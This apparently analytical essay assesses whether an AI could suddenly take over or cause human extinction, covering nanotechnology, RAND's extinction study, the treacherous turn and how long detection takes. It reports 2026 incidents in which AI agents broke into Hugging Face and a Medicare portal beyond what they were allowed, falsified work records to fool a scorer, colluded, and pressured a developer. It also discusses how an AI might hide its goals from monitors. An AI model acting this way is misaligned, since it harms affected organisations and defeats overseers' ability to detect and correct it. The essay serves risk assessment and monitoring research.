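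### Molecular nanotechnology

Chemists normally make a substance by mixing ingredients and letting the molecules collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed using tiny mechanical arms to hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a method he called mechanosynthesis. The idea is alarming because machines built this way might copy themselves. If a factory too small to see and all its copies could each make another every hour, without running short of material or energy, there would be about a billion after thirty hours. Drexler calculated that such machines would break no law of physics, and that stiff, diamond-like parts would stay in position accurately enough despite vibration from heat. His book contains designs for gears, bearings and arms, but no tested way to build the first machine.

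Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked the idea in 2001. His first objection, which he called "fat fingers", was that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, and arms made of atoms would not fit into the space. His second, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would bond to the arm carrying it and could not be released. Drexler answered that he had never proposed arms that grip single atoms, and that living cells already put molecules together in precise places. When *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them in 2003, Smalley replied that cell machinery works in water, so it cannot make most of the hard materials Drexler wanted. Drexler said his machines would work dry. Smalley did not believe such chemistry was possible, and he finished by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

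Smalley spent much of his effort criticizing a design that Drexler had not proposed. But he was right to ask which reactions would work reliably outside water for many products, and Drexler could offer only calculations. The US National Research Council reached a similar view in a 2006 review. Its committee accepted that theorists could calculate how such a factory might perform, but did not think anyone could predict which reactions would work in practice, how often they would go wrong or how fast they would run. It recommended funding experiments to compare with the theory.

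A small group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, had already started on that. Led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, it hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It concentrated on diamond and on diamondoids, hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms form the same strong cages as in diamond. One of the group's early simulations tested a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. With a germanium tip it failed four times out of five, because the pair tended to come away with the tool, and with a silicon tip it failed every time. This is very close to Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. In a later simulation by the group, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

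Nobody found out which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had joined the project after criticising the idea in public, led its only experimental team. He spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. When the probe's tip lost its shape, his team had to move it to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back, which could be slow. They switched to silicon and used the probe to flip a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration faded out in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

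In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials went through this history to judge the "diamondoid bacteria" of *AGI Ruin*. The phrase seems to be Yudkowsky's own, and no scientific literature uses it. The physicist guessed that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories of Drexler's kind were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty, whom the physicist consulted, said that after 33 years of using probes to move single atoms on surfaces, nobody had assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure that way. "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon," he wrote. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

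Researchers in neighbouring fields have made plenty of progress. Chemists have built molecular lifts and axles, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2016, and a molecular arm that moves cargo from one place to another. Others fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Living cells are the only machines that gather their own materials, find their own energy and copy themselves, and none of these devices does any of the three.

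The best reply to the critique was that it addressed the wrong question. One defender of the scenario agreed that ordinary human research would not produce a nanofactory soon, but asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The defender guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory and about 5% for one made of diamondoid, since many other materials might work. The physicist put the chance for diamondoid between 0 and 10%, so they hardly differed on that. The physicist also thought it very likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible in principle.

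They disagreed about laboratories. The physicist argued that if the AI employs people, they work at human speed, and if it wants an automated laboratory, people have to build that first, which would probably take more than a few years. The defender thought it might take less than a year if an obedient country did the building. But the defender conceded a lot by assuming a million superintelligences, a nation of helpers, no need for secrecy and a period of years, and by not claiming that the technology would come before the takeover. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't support the one-week timeline in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

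Yudkowsky has moved from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the older word made people think of diamond. The physicist pointed out that all bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the ordinary strong bonds of organic chemistry. Presumably Yudkowsky means an organism made much tougher by using strong bonds where living cells rely on weak ones. But weak bonds are useful because a cell can undo them when it needs to take something apart. And without diamond's stiffness, the nanomachine begins to look a lot like an engineered microbe, with parts that wobble and drift, steps that fail at random, and a need for constant repair.

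### Diseases, bombs and greenhouse gases

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led the most direct attempt to work out whether an AI could kill everyone by means people already understand. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three hoped to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

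RAND's team judged nuclear weapons the least likely route. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed off the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought an extinction-level pandemic could probably be designed, but that an attacker would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. They could not tell whether this was a likely risk but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility", according to the full report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

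Surprisingly, RAND's report found that changing the climate could kill everyone. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are much stronger than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. Carbon dioxide would not do this, since people could move towards the poles. The report is known for its scepticism, but it calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though RAND's researchers were unsure what an AI would contribute.

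It did so with a method that gives little support to the sudden-takeover scenario. Making that much gas would take a large chemical industry and probably years, and the planet would then need time to heat up. Scientists would be measuring the air throughout. RAND's team concluded that none of the three catastrophes could cause extinction by accident. An AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the people were gone. The team thought someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

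In a reply called *Yes RAND AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, asked why a superintelligence would restrict itself to three methods that people at RAND had thought of. That is a fair objection, but the reply still has to show how an AI could kill everyone, and it doesn't name another method. Its better argument is that conquerors rarely kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million. An AI could take control with limited violence and then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the rest of humanity.

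The Dutch figure doesn't account for the German army, which was already in the country when the bombs fell. An AI would need an equivalent force before a small massacre could make billions of people obey. Still, an AI could plausibly take control first and cause extinction later, at its own pace. Extinction would then be easier to cause but no longer sudden, since people would already know exactly who ruled them.

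Biologists have also warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, wrote in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to detect such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it. They asked their colleagues not to make one. At meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, researchers discussed which earlier steps should also be off limits.

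Mirror bacteria are the closest thing in the scientific literature to Yudkowsky's self-copying machine, and the experts who warned about them have no stake in his argument. Their warning counts against the view that nothing of the kind could exist. They also worked out the danger largely by reasoning from existing biology, without building a mirror bacterium, which is a small point in favour of the power of reasoning. But they expected the first one to take at least a decade and a great deal of money, because nobody can yet build a complete living cell from scratch, mirrored or not. Nobody knows how well it would grow on nutrients suited to ordinary life, either.

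Much public worry is about a nearer risk, that today's chatbots might teach beginners dangerous laboratory skills. Language models already beat experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind, tested whether this carries over to real laboratory work. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet-only group.

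Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from the separate tasks and estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though the estimate ranged from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. The models dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has used the much stronger models of 2026.

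The result matters even less for the sudden-takeover scenario. The trial measured how well untrained people follow advice, and a superintelligence would have no reason to rely on such people. It could hire professionals or send orders to existing robotic laboratories. The trial does show that knowing the right answer on paper and getting it to work in a laboratory are different skills, and that the second was still scarce when advice was readily available.

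### Whether thought can replace experiment

The main question is still open. People may be slow at nanotechnology and biology because they are bad at guessing what will work, and a far better guesser might need hardly any experiments. Luuk tried to set a limit on how far better guessing could replace experiments, as part of his argument that even a superintelligence would gain new knowledge slowly in physical fields.

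His simulation is a search through a pool of ideas. Some ideas are productive and most are useless, and an agent has to test them one at a time. Certain ideas become testable only after others have worked, as in a real science. The agent's intelligence is a number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If r is the share of productive ideas in the pool, then

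*chance of picking a productive idea = β + (1 − β) × r*

Suppose one idea in twenty is productive. A superintelligent agent, with β = 0.9, picks a productive idea 90.5% of the time. An ordinary one, with β = 0.1, does so 14.5% of the time, so the superintelligence finds its next success about six times as fast. As productive ideas get rarer, this speed-up grows towards nine, the ratio of the two agents' intelligence (0.9 ÷ 0.1), but cannot exceed it.

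Luuk ran each of six versions of the search 100 times. The table gives the average time to find everything, in units of the time a digital test takes.

| Version | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added useless ideas | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge in place, three useless ideas added for every real one | 98 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
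| Digital field, little knowledge | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with ten points that need approval | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical field, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same, with ten points that need approval | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The first two rows show what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Extra useless ideas raise the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because they make the ordinary agent much slower. The superintelligence gets no faster, so it can have a large advantage over people and still make slow progress. Approval points slow the superintelligence by a larger factor than the ordinary agent, because it loses little time to anything else. In the digital field, they make the superintelligence nearly five times slower and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower.

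In the physical field, even a perfect agent, which never picks badly, needed 902 units, against 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk describes this gap, of about 95 times, as a hard floor under progress, but it arises mostly because he set the length of a physical test at 100 units. The perfect agent carried out about nine tests in either field. His ceiling of nine on the speed-up likewise results from giving ordinary researchers a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and the simulated speed-up in the physical field was 55. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, and Luuk himself says that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

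The simulation's most important assumption is that even a perfect agent, which knows in advance which idea will work, must test that idea before going further. An engineer who could predict results that well would skip most of the tests and check only the finished product. People who say a superintelligence could use reasoning in place of most experiments have this ability in mind, and the simulation rules it out from the start.

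Protein structure is the best example of prediction doing this. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment could take months or years. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted about two thirds of the shapes roughly as accurately as experiments had measured them. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters had worked out fewer than 200,000 in five decades. Prediction has since started to help design new proteins. In 2023 a University of Washington team reported that about 19% of the designs they tested using a program called RFdiffusion did what they were meant to. That was roughly a hundred times the rate of their previous method, far above Luuk's ceiling of nine.

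Prediction has to start from existing knowledge. AlphaFold learned from nearly all the structures that experimenters had spent those five decades measuring. Luuk argues that Archimedes, though presumably as clever as Einstein, could not have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and measurements. An AI would have those, but in a field such as mechanosynthesis on diamond it would have hardly anything to learn from, since the experiments failed. Four in five of the new protein designs still did not work.

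Bostrom thought a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that reasoning becomes knowledge only once somebody confirms it, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. The example suits science better than weapons. The builders of the first atomic bombs trusted their calculations enough to use the uranium design on Hiroshima without a full-scale test, though they did test the more complicated plutonium design. Their calculations relied on numbers from years of smaller experiments.

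Speed depends on how many tests have to happen one after another because each needs the results of the last. A laboratory can test thousands of protein designs side by side, so testing dozens instead saves a lot of money but perhaps very little time. Three rounds of a day each would take three days, while a hundred rounds of a month each would take more than eight years. The perfect agent's nine tests would fit into two weeks only if each took no more than about a day and a half.

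A superintelligence could shorten the rounds of testing as well as reduce their number, for example by inventing better instruments. Luuk accepts that this could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves it out. But the AI would still have to wait for cells to divide and parts to arrive. Luuk's example of slow science, drug development, is a little misleading, because many of the years go into making sure the drug is safe, which an attacker could skip. However, the AI in *AGI Ruin* waits until it is almost sure to win, and it is difficult to be almost sure that an untried weapon will work on everybody.

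The claim that experiments make a sudden takeover impossible is too strong, and Luuk's numbers aren't enough to support it. An AI could go from an idea to a working nanofactory in a week only if it needed very few rounds of experiments, and in that field people have never completed the first round. A week is less absurd in biology, where so much is already known, but nothing in the record suggests that a few rounds would be enough to make something that kills everyone.

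### The last survivors and the power supply

A weapon that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Scientific American reports the RAND team's view that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, the weapon would have to miss no more than one person in two million. The survivors would be people on remote islands, at polar stations or in submarines, or people who had shut themselves away in time, and whatever protected them from the first attack would help against the next.

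The AI would not need a single perfect weapon if it could keep attacking. RAND researchers suggest that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so that none had to be nearly complete, and that a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from a collapse that some people survive but after which they can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Such a collapse would be enough to end any resistance. An AI that only wanted to be rid of competition might stop there, since the fate of the remaining survivors would hardly matter to its plans.

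To hunt down survivors, the AI would have to keep running, and this is the harder requirement. According to RAND's report, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need fuel and repairs, and data centres need cooling, spare parts and people to replace what breaks. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, using parts from thousands of suppliers.

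An AI might not need much of this at first. The 2,000 stolen GPUs that Sable runs on would draw perhaps three megawatts with cooling, about as much as one large wind turbine produces in a good wind. With spare chips and some machines for repairs, a small installation like that could conceivably last for years. To grow, or to keep running after the spares ran out, the AI would have to make chips, which would require mines, chemical plants and factories, as well as people or robots to do the physical work.

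Robots are the obvious candidate for an AI's workforce. About 4.7 million industrial robots were at work in 2024, but most are bolted to the floor and repeat one task, and people load, clean and repair them. More flexible robots are coming. A RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". If companies build those millions for ordinary commercial reasons, much of the workforce a hostile AI needs would already exist. That could well happen, but it would take years and be publicly visible, so it fits the gradual takeover scenarios better than the sudden one.

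Nanotechnology is so prominent in the sudden takeover story because it could replace human industry, which matters more than its better-known use as a weapon. A machine that can build anything, including itself, could also build power plants and computers. An AI with that technology could attack as soon as it was ready. Otherwise it would have to keep people working, as Sable does at first. An engineered disease looks like the most feasible way to kill everyone, but by itself it would leave the AI without a power supply. Nanotechnology would solve both problems, but nobody knows how to build it.

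An AI could get round this if its goal did not require it to survive. It could then attack earlier than in any of these stories, but it would be unable to deal with the survivors, so the likely result would be a catastrophe short of extinction.

The most useful evidence for bringing the two sides closer would be a count of how many rounds of experiment an AI needs. Researchers could give successive models the same harmless but difficult physical task, such as developing a new battery material in an automated laboratory, and record the number and length of the rounds. If the number fell from dozens to two or three as the models improved, Luuk's picture would be wrong on the key point. If it stayed in the dozens while the models got much better at everything else, a one-week timeline would look very unlikely. Having the models write down their predictions before each experiment would also help,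 in fields with little earlier data to learn from.

The first sign of progress in nanotechnology would be a modest one, a probe that can repeatedly build a simple three-dimensional structure atom by atom. A non-biological machine that copied itself from raw materials would be a much more serious sign. To judge how much the AI depends on people, we can track how long a data centre and its power plant can run with nobody on site, and later how long a chip factory can. Companies will probably try to lengthen those periods anyway, because staff are expensive.

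## Could an AI prepare an attack without being noticed?

A takeover that requires laboratories, materials and electricity would give people many chances to notice it. The AI could hide its goals by doing its job well, but hiding its preparations would be much harder, because it would have to keep developers, suppliers, banks and security staff from noticing what it was doing.

### Good behaviour from an AI with bad goals

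Suppose an AI wants something its developers don't want, and understands that they would retrain it or switch it off if they knew. It would lose if it rebelled while weak, but if it cooperates, the developers will keep it running, give it more computing power and trust it with more important work, all of which will help it later. It therefore has reason to behave well until it expects a rebellion to succeed. This change in behavior is called the treacherous turn, and the reasoning behind it explains why Bostrom's AI goes through a hidden phase.

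An AI with good goals would behave the same way, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, and it is weaker the more patient a bad AI would be. Suppose developers think a new system is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that one with good goals always passes their tests. If a system with bad goals would fail nine times in ten, a pass cuts the chance of bad goals from 50% to 9%. If it would fail only one time in fifty, a pass cuts the chance only to 49.5%.

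To prepare an attack without being noticed, an AI would need goals that last beyond its current task, knowledge that people are training and testing it, and good judgment of its own chances of success. Every copy would also have to maintain the deception in every conversation. A superintelligence could presumably do all this, but the systems that come before it might manage only some of it.

Developers can try to catch an AI preparing an attack by giving it tests that look like real opportunities, or by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Both methods are becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise tests and their written reasoning has become a less dependable guide to why they act.

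### Why weaker systems might give a warning

Many people who accept this logic still expect warning shots. Before any AI can take over the world, there will probably be AIs that can do serious damage but overestimate their chances. Others would have good reason not to wait. If an AI has a 10% chance of success today and expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has different goals, it will never get a better chance.

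MIRI itself expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". That mix would make premature attempts more likely, because an AI might be very good at breaking into computers but poor at predicting whether anyone will find out.

The usual reply is that a very fast takeoff leaves no time for a useful warning. MIRI says the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to master Go from nothing. If an AI went from being able to do serious damage to being able to take over in the same time, it might make no mistakes, or make one that nobody understood until it was too late. A warning only helps if people can notice it, understand it and respond before the AI is ready.

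This reply works only if capability jumps suddenly, and the public record so far shows fast but fairly steady progress. If millions of AI copies were at work in the dangerous range for a year, it would be surprising if none acted too soon.

People could still waste the warnings. If developers punish only the misbehaviour they find, the next system may learn either to stop misbehaving or to hide its misbehaviour better, and for a while the developers would see the same improvement in both cases.

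### An AI that waits for decades

In the sudden-takeover scenario, the AI acts so fast that it doesn't have to hide its plans for long. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines an AI that waits instead. Because it does not age, it could spend years or decades earning trust and making itself useful in power grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains. Once people could no longer manage without it, they would hardly be able to resist.

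This AI doesn't need speed, so it would be dangerous even if takeoff were slow or nobody could build a molecular factory in a week. It also has much less to hide, because nearly everything it does before it attacks is work that people want done. The world would look much as it does in the gradual scenarios, except that one AI would be planning the outcome.

However, the AI has to keep its secret and avoid being replaced for much longer. Suppose there is a fixed chance each month that people will discover its intentions or replace it with a system that doesn't share them. The table shows the AI's chance of avoiding both for a week (as in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter), three years (as in the Sable story) and thirty years.

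| Monthly risk of discovery or replacement | One week | Three years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.98% | 96% | 70% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 70% | 3% |
| 5% | 98.8% | 16% | Practically zero |

An AI with a 1% monthly risk of being noticed could prepare for a week with little danger, but over thirty years it would almost certainly be noticed. In practice the risk would change over time, and it might fall as people came to depend on the AI and stopped checking it, or if the AI could pass its goals on to its successors. But waiting thirty years would also give somebody time to build a rival superintelligence, so patience suits an AI that has no serious competitors and can prevent new ones. Yampolskiy's scenario is also very hard to test, because even twenty years of perfect behaviour would be little evidence against it.

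### How long the 2026 incidents went unseen

In 2026 several AI agents did things that nobody had authorised, and there are records of how long people took to find out. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

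There had been earlier signs, as the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests. In mid-May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving each other messages, and one of its teams noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the messages were.

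The other well-documented case took longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

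OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and admits that the company should have responded better. The Australian government had missed the breach too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

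The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts by AI agents to break into the website of Canada's national archives on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled other activity by the company's agents.

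| Unauthorised activity | Date | Who found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 5 days at most |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI, which traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Access to Medicare data | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 8 weeks |
| Access to Medicare data | 18 June | The Australian agency, on 11 September | 12 weeks |
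| Attempts on the Canadian archives | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, by 28 September | Up to 4 months |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems fairly quickly, while OpenAI took longer to find out what its agents were doing. Some of the delay came from people who saw part of what was happening but did not realise how serious it was, a problem that better monitoring alone would not fix.

### What the agents were hiding, and from whom

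These delays would be more worrying if the agents had been trying to deceive people. The best evidence on their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted the investigation over six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

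Many of these agents had tasks that, through an oversight, were impossible to complete honestly. They soon found a way to produce the right answers anyway. METR concluded, in line with Christiano's account, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would check the record of their work for signs of cheating, but as far as METR could tell, it did not.

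The agents did try to falsify the record of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were misleading in places, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records. They were otherwise indiscreet. They discussed their plans in messages that people could read afterwards, and one reacted to finding the others with "OH MY GOD!" An AI that meant to deceive its developers for months would have to be far more careful.

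METR's investigation mostly covered one week, and the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios reports that the agents in that break-in could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that OpenAI used to monitor its security. An AI trying to stay hidden could have made much better use of that access.

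War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns against reading human motives into AI agents' behaviour, but does not present this as reassuring. A system that learns to get good scores may hide a shortcut because hiding it earns a better score, not out of malice. If so, ordinary training could produce concealment long before an AI had a plan to take over.

Some agents refused to take part in what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". Such refusals could make a large conspiracy difficult. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in a thousand chance of reporting a plan to a human, there would be a 70% chance that at least one would report it. But copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so they might all keep quiet.

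### A week on computers and years in the physical world

The incidents show that unauthorised action by AI agents can go unseen for days or weeks. That is nearly as much secrecy as the fastest version of the scenario needs, since the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter takes only about a week. OpenAI took at least that long to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Building the weapon within a week looks much harder than keeping the plan secret for that long.

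The incidents do not show that an AI could keep a long, worldwide physical plan secret. The agents acted only on computers and did not have to order materials, run a laboratory or explain missing money. They also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's commercial products, and OpenAI says the monitoring in those products would have recognised what they did as unsafe. Associated Press reports that industry critics blame many of the incidents on security lapses at the companies, so an AI that went unnoticed there might still be caught under more careful monitoring.

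OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back through old records, and there may be other incidents that nobody has found. A long conspiracy in the physical world would be harder to miss, though, because it would leave evidence with suppliers, banks and police forces as well as in one company's logs. To keep it secret, the AI would have to deceive all of them, or give each an innocent explanation for the part they saw.

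### Were the incidents warning shots?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" to the world, according to Muncaster (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine. The attack was visible and survivable, and it prompted people to act. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. In September it paused training and tool use for its top models after another agent got past limits on internet access. It then held back a new version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported.

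Governments responded more slowly. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. President Trump preferred a voluntary framework. Information Age expects the Medicare breach to help the Australian government introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

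The pauses were real, but AI development continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than six weeks after it stopped training the model that led the attack. War on the Rocks warns that the industry's calls to slow down could become "performative restraint". The warning had the most effect on the company that caused the incident, and where the remedy required little sacrifice. Whether companies would accept a long and expensive delay is still unknown.

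The incidents support the prediction that weaker systems will act too soon. The July agents attacked a real company for a test score, with no prospect of lasting control. In another case reported by the Associated Press, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software developer during a UK government test. It was "very difficult to shift" from its attack, even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. An AI hiding bad goals would have had strong reason to stop and apologise.

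MIRI also predicts that AIs will attempt deception before they are good at it, so the incidents don't show which side is right about what comes next. One of the three investigators thought the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the cheating people knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The investigator also expected that agents could probably run a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months, and wasn't sure there would be another warning as clear. This is one person's judgement, and a hidden operation inside a company is much easier than a hidden plan to kill everyone.

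People also kept finding problems. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The scripts were never run, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI was unsure why the agent had written them.

### Measuring whether AIs can keep secrets

Better investigations would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether the agents in an incident deceived people, whether they colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The researchers should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy fixes the cause. If the same behaviour returned in a better-hidden form after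 the remedy, that would be strong evidence that training was teaching AIs to conceal it.

Companies could also estimate how many incidents they are missing. Suppose two teams search the same records separately. One finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, leaving about 10 that neither has seen. This method underestimates the total if some incidents are hard for everyone to find, as well-hidden ones would be, so companies should also plant fake incidents of increasing subtlety and record how long their monitors take to detect them.

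Detection times are most informative when compared with the time an AI would need to carry out its plan. If companies regularly caught unauthorised activity within hours, even as their models became more capable, a secret plan lasting three years would look very unlikely. If detection still took several weeks while AIs got faster, an AI could do much more before anyone noticed. A separate exercise could test the physical part of the scenario. People playing the AI would try to organise a large but harmless project through front companies and hired workers, to see whether any supplier, bank or police force became suspicious.

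The clearest evidence for a treacherous turn would be an AI that repeatedly passed up easy gains when it thought people were watching and took them when it thought nobody was. The agents of July 2026 were far less patient than that. If researchers found this pattern in a later model, they would have much less reason to trust the good behaviour of its successors.

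## Why this scenario is so prominent and how likely researchers think it is

The sudden takeover is the best-known account of how AI could cause human extinction. Only one survey, from 2020, seems to have asked researchers how likely it is compared with other AI catastrophes. On average, the respondents considered it no more likely than the slower ones.

### The 2020 survey

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent their survey to 135 researchers in August 2020 and summarised the results in 2021. Most of the researchers worked on AI safety or governance at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and estimate the probability that each scenario was the cause.

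| Scenario | Mean probability, given an AI-caused existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence": one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2: many AIs seek influence and then fail catastrophically | 16% |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people lose influence | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
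| Something else | 25% |

"Given" matters a great deal here. If engine failure caused 16% of plane crashes, that would tell you nothing about how often planes crash. To get the chance that a scenario will actually happen, you have to multiply:

*chance of the scenario = chance of an AI catastrophe × the scenario's share, given a catastrophe*

According to Astral Codex Ten, the same respondents gave a median estimate of about 10% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying 10% by 16% gives 1.6%.

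That figure is very rough, because the people who think a catastrophe is likely may also be the ones who expect it to be sudden. Suppose one respondent in ten gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and assigns 60% of it to the superintelligence scenario, while the other nine give a 5% chance and assign 10% of it to that scenario. Multiplying the two averages gives 2%, but working out each person's probability for the scenario and then averaging gives nearly 6%.

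The survey's description of the scenario is also broader than the sudden-takeover story. In it, the AI becomes capable "quickly", with no mention of days or weeks, and the future then contains very little of what we value, which need not mean that everyone dies. Sudden takeover followed by human extinction is a special case of this description, so its share can't be larger.

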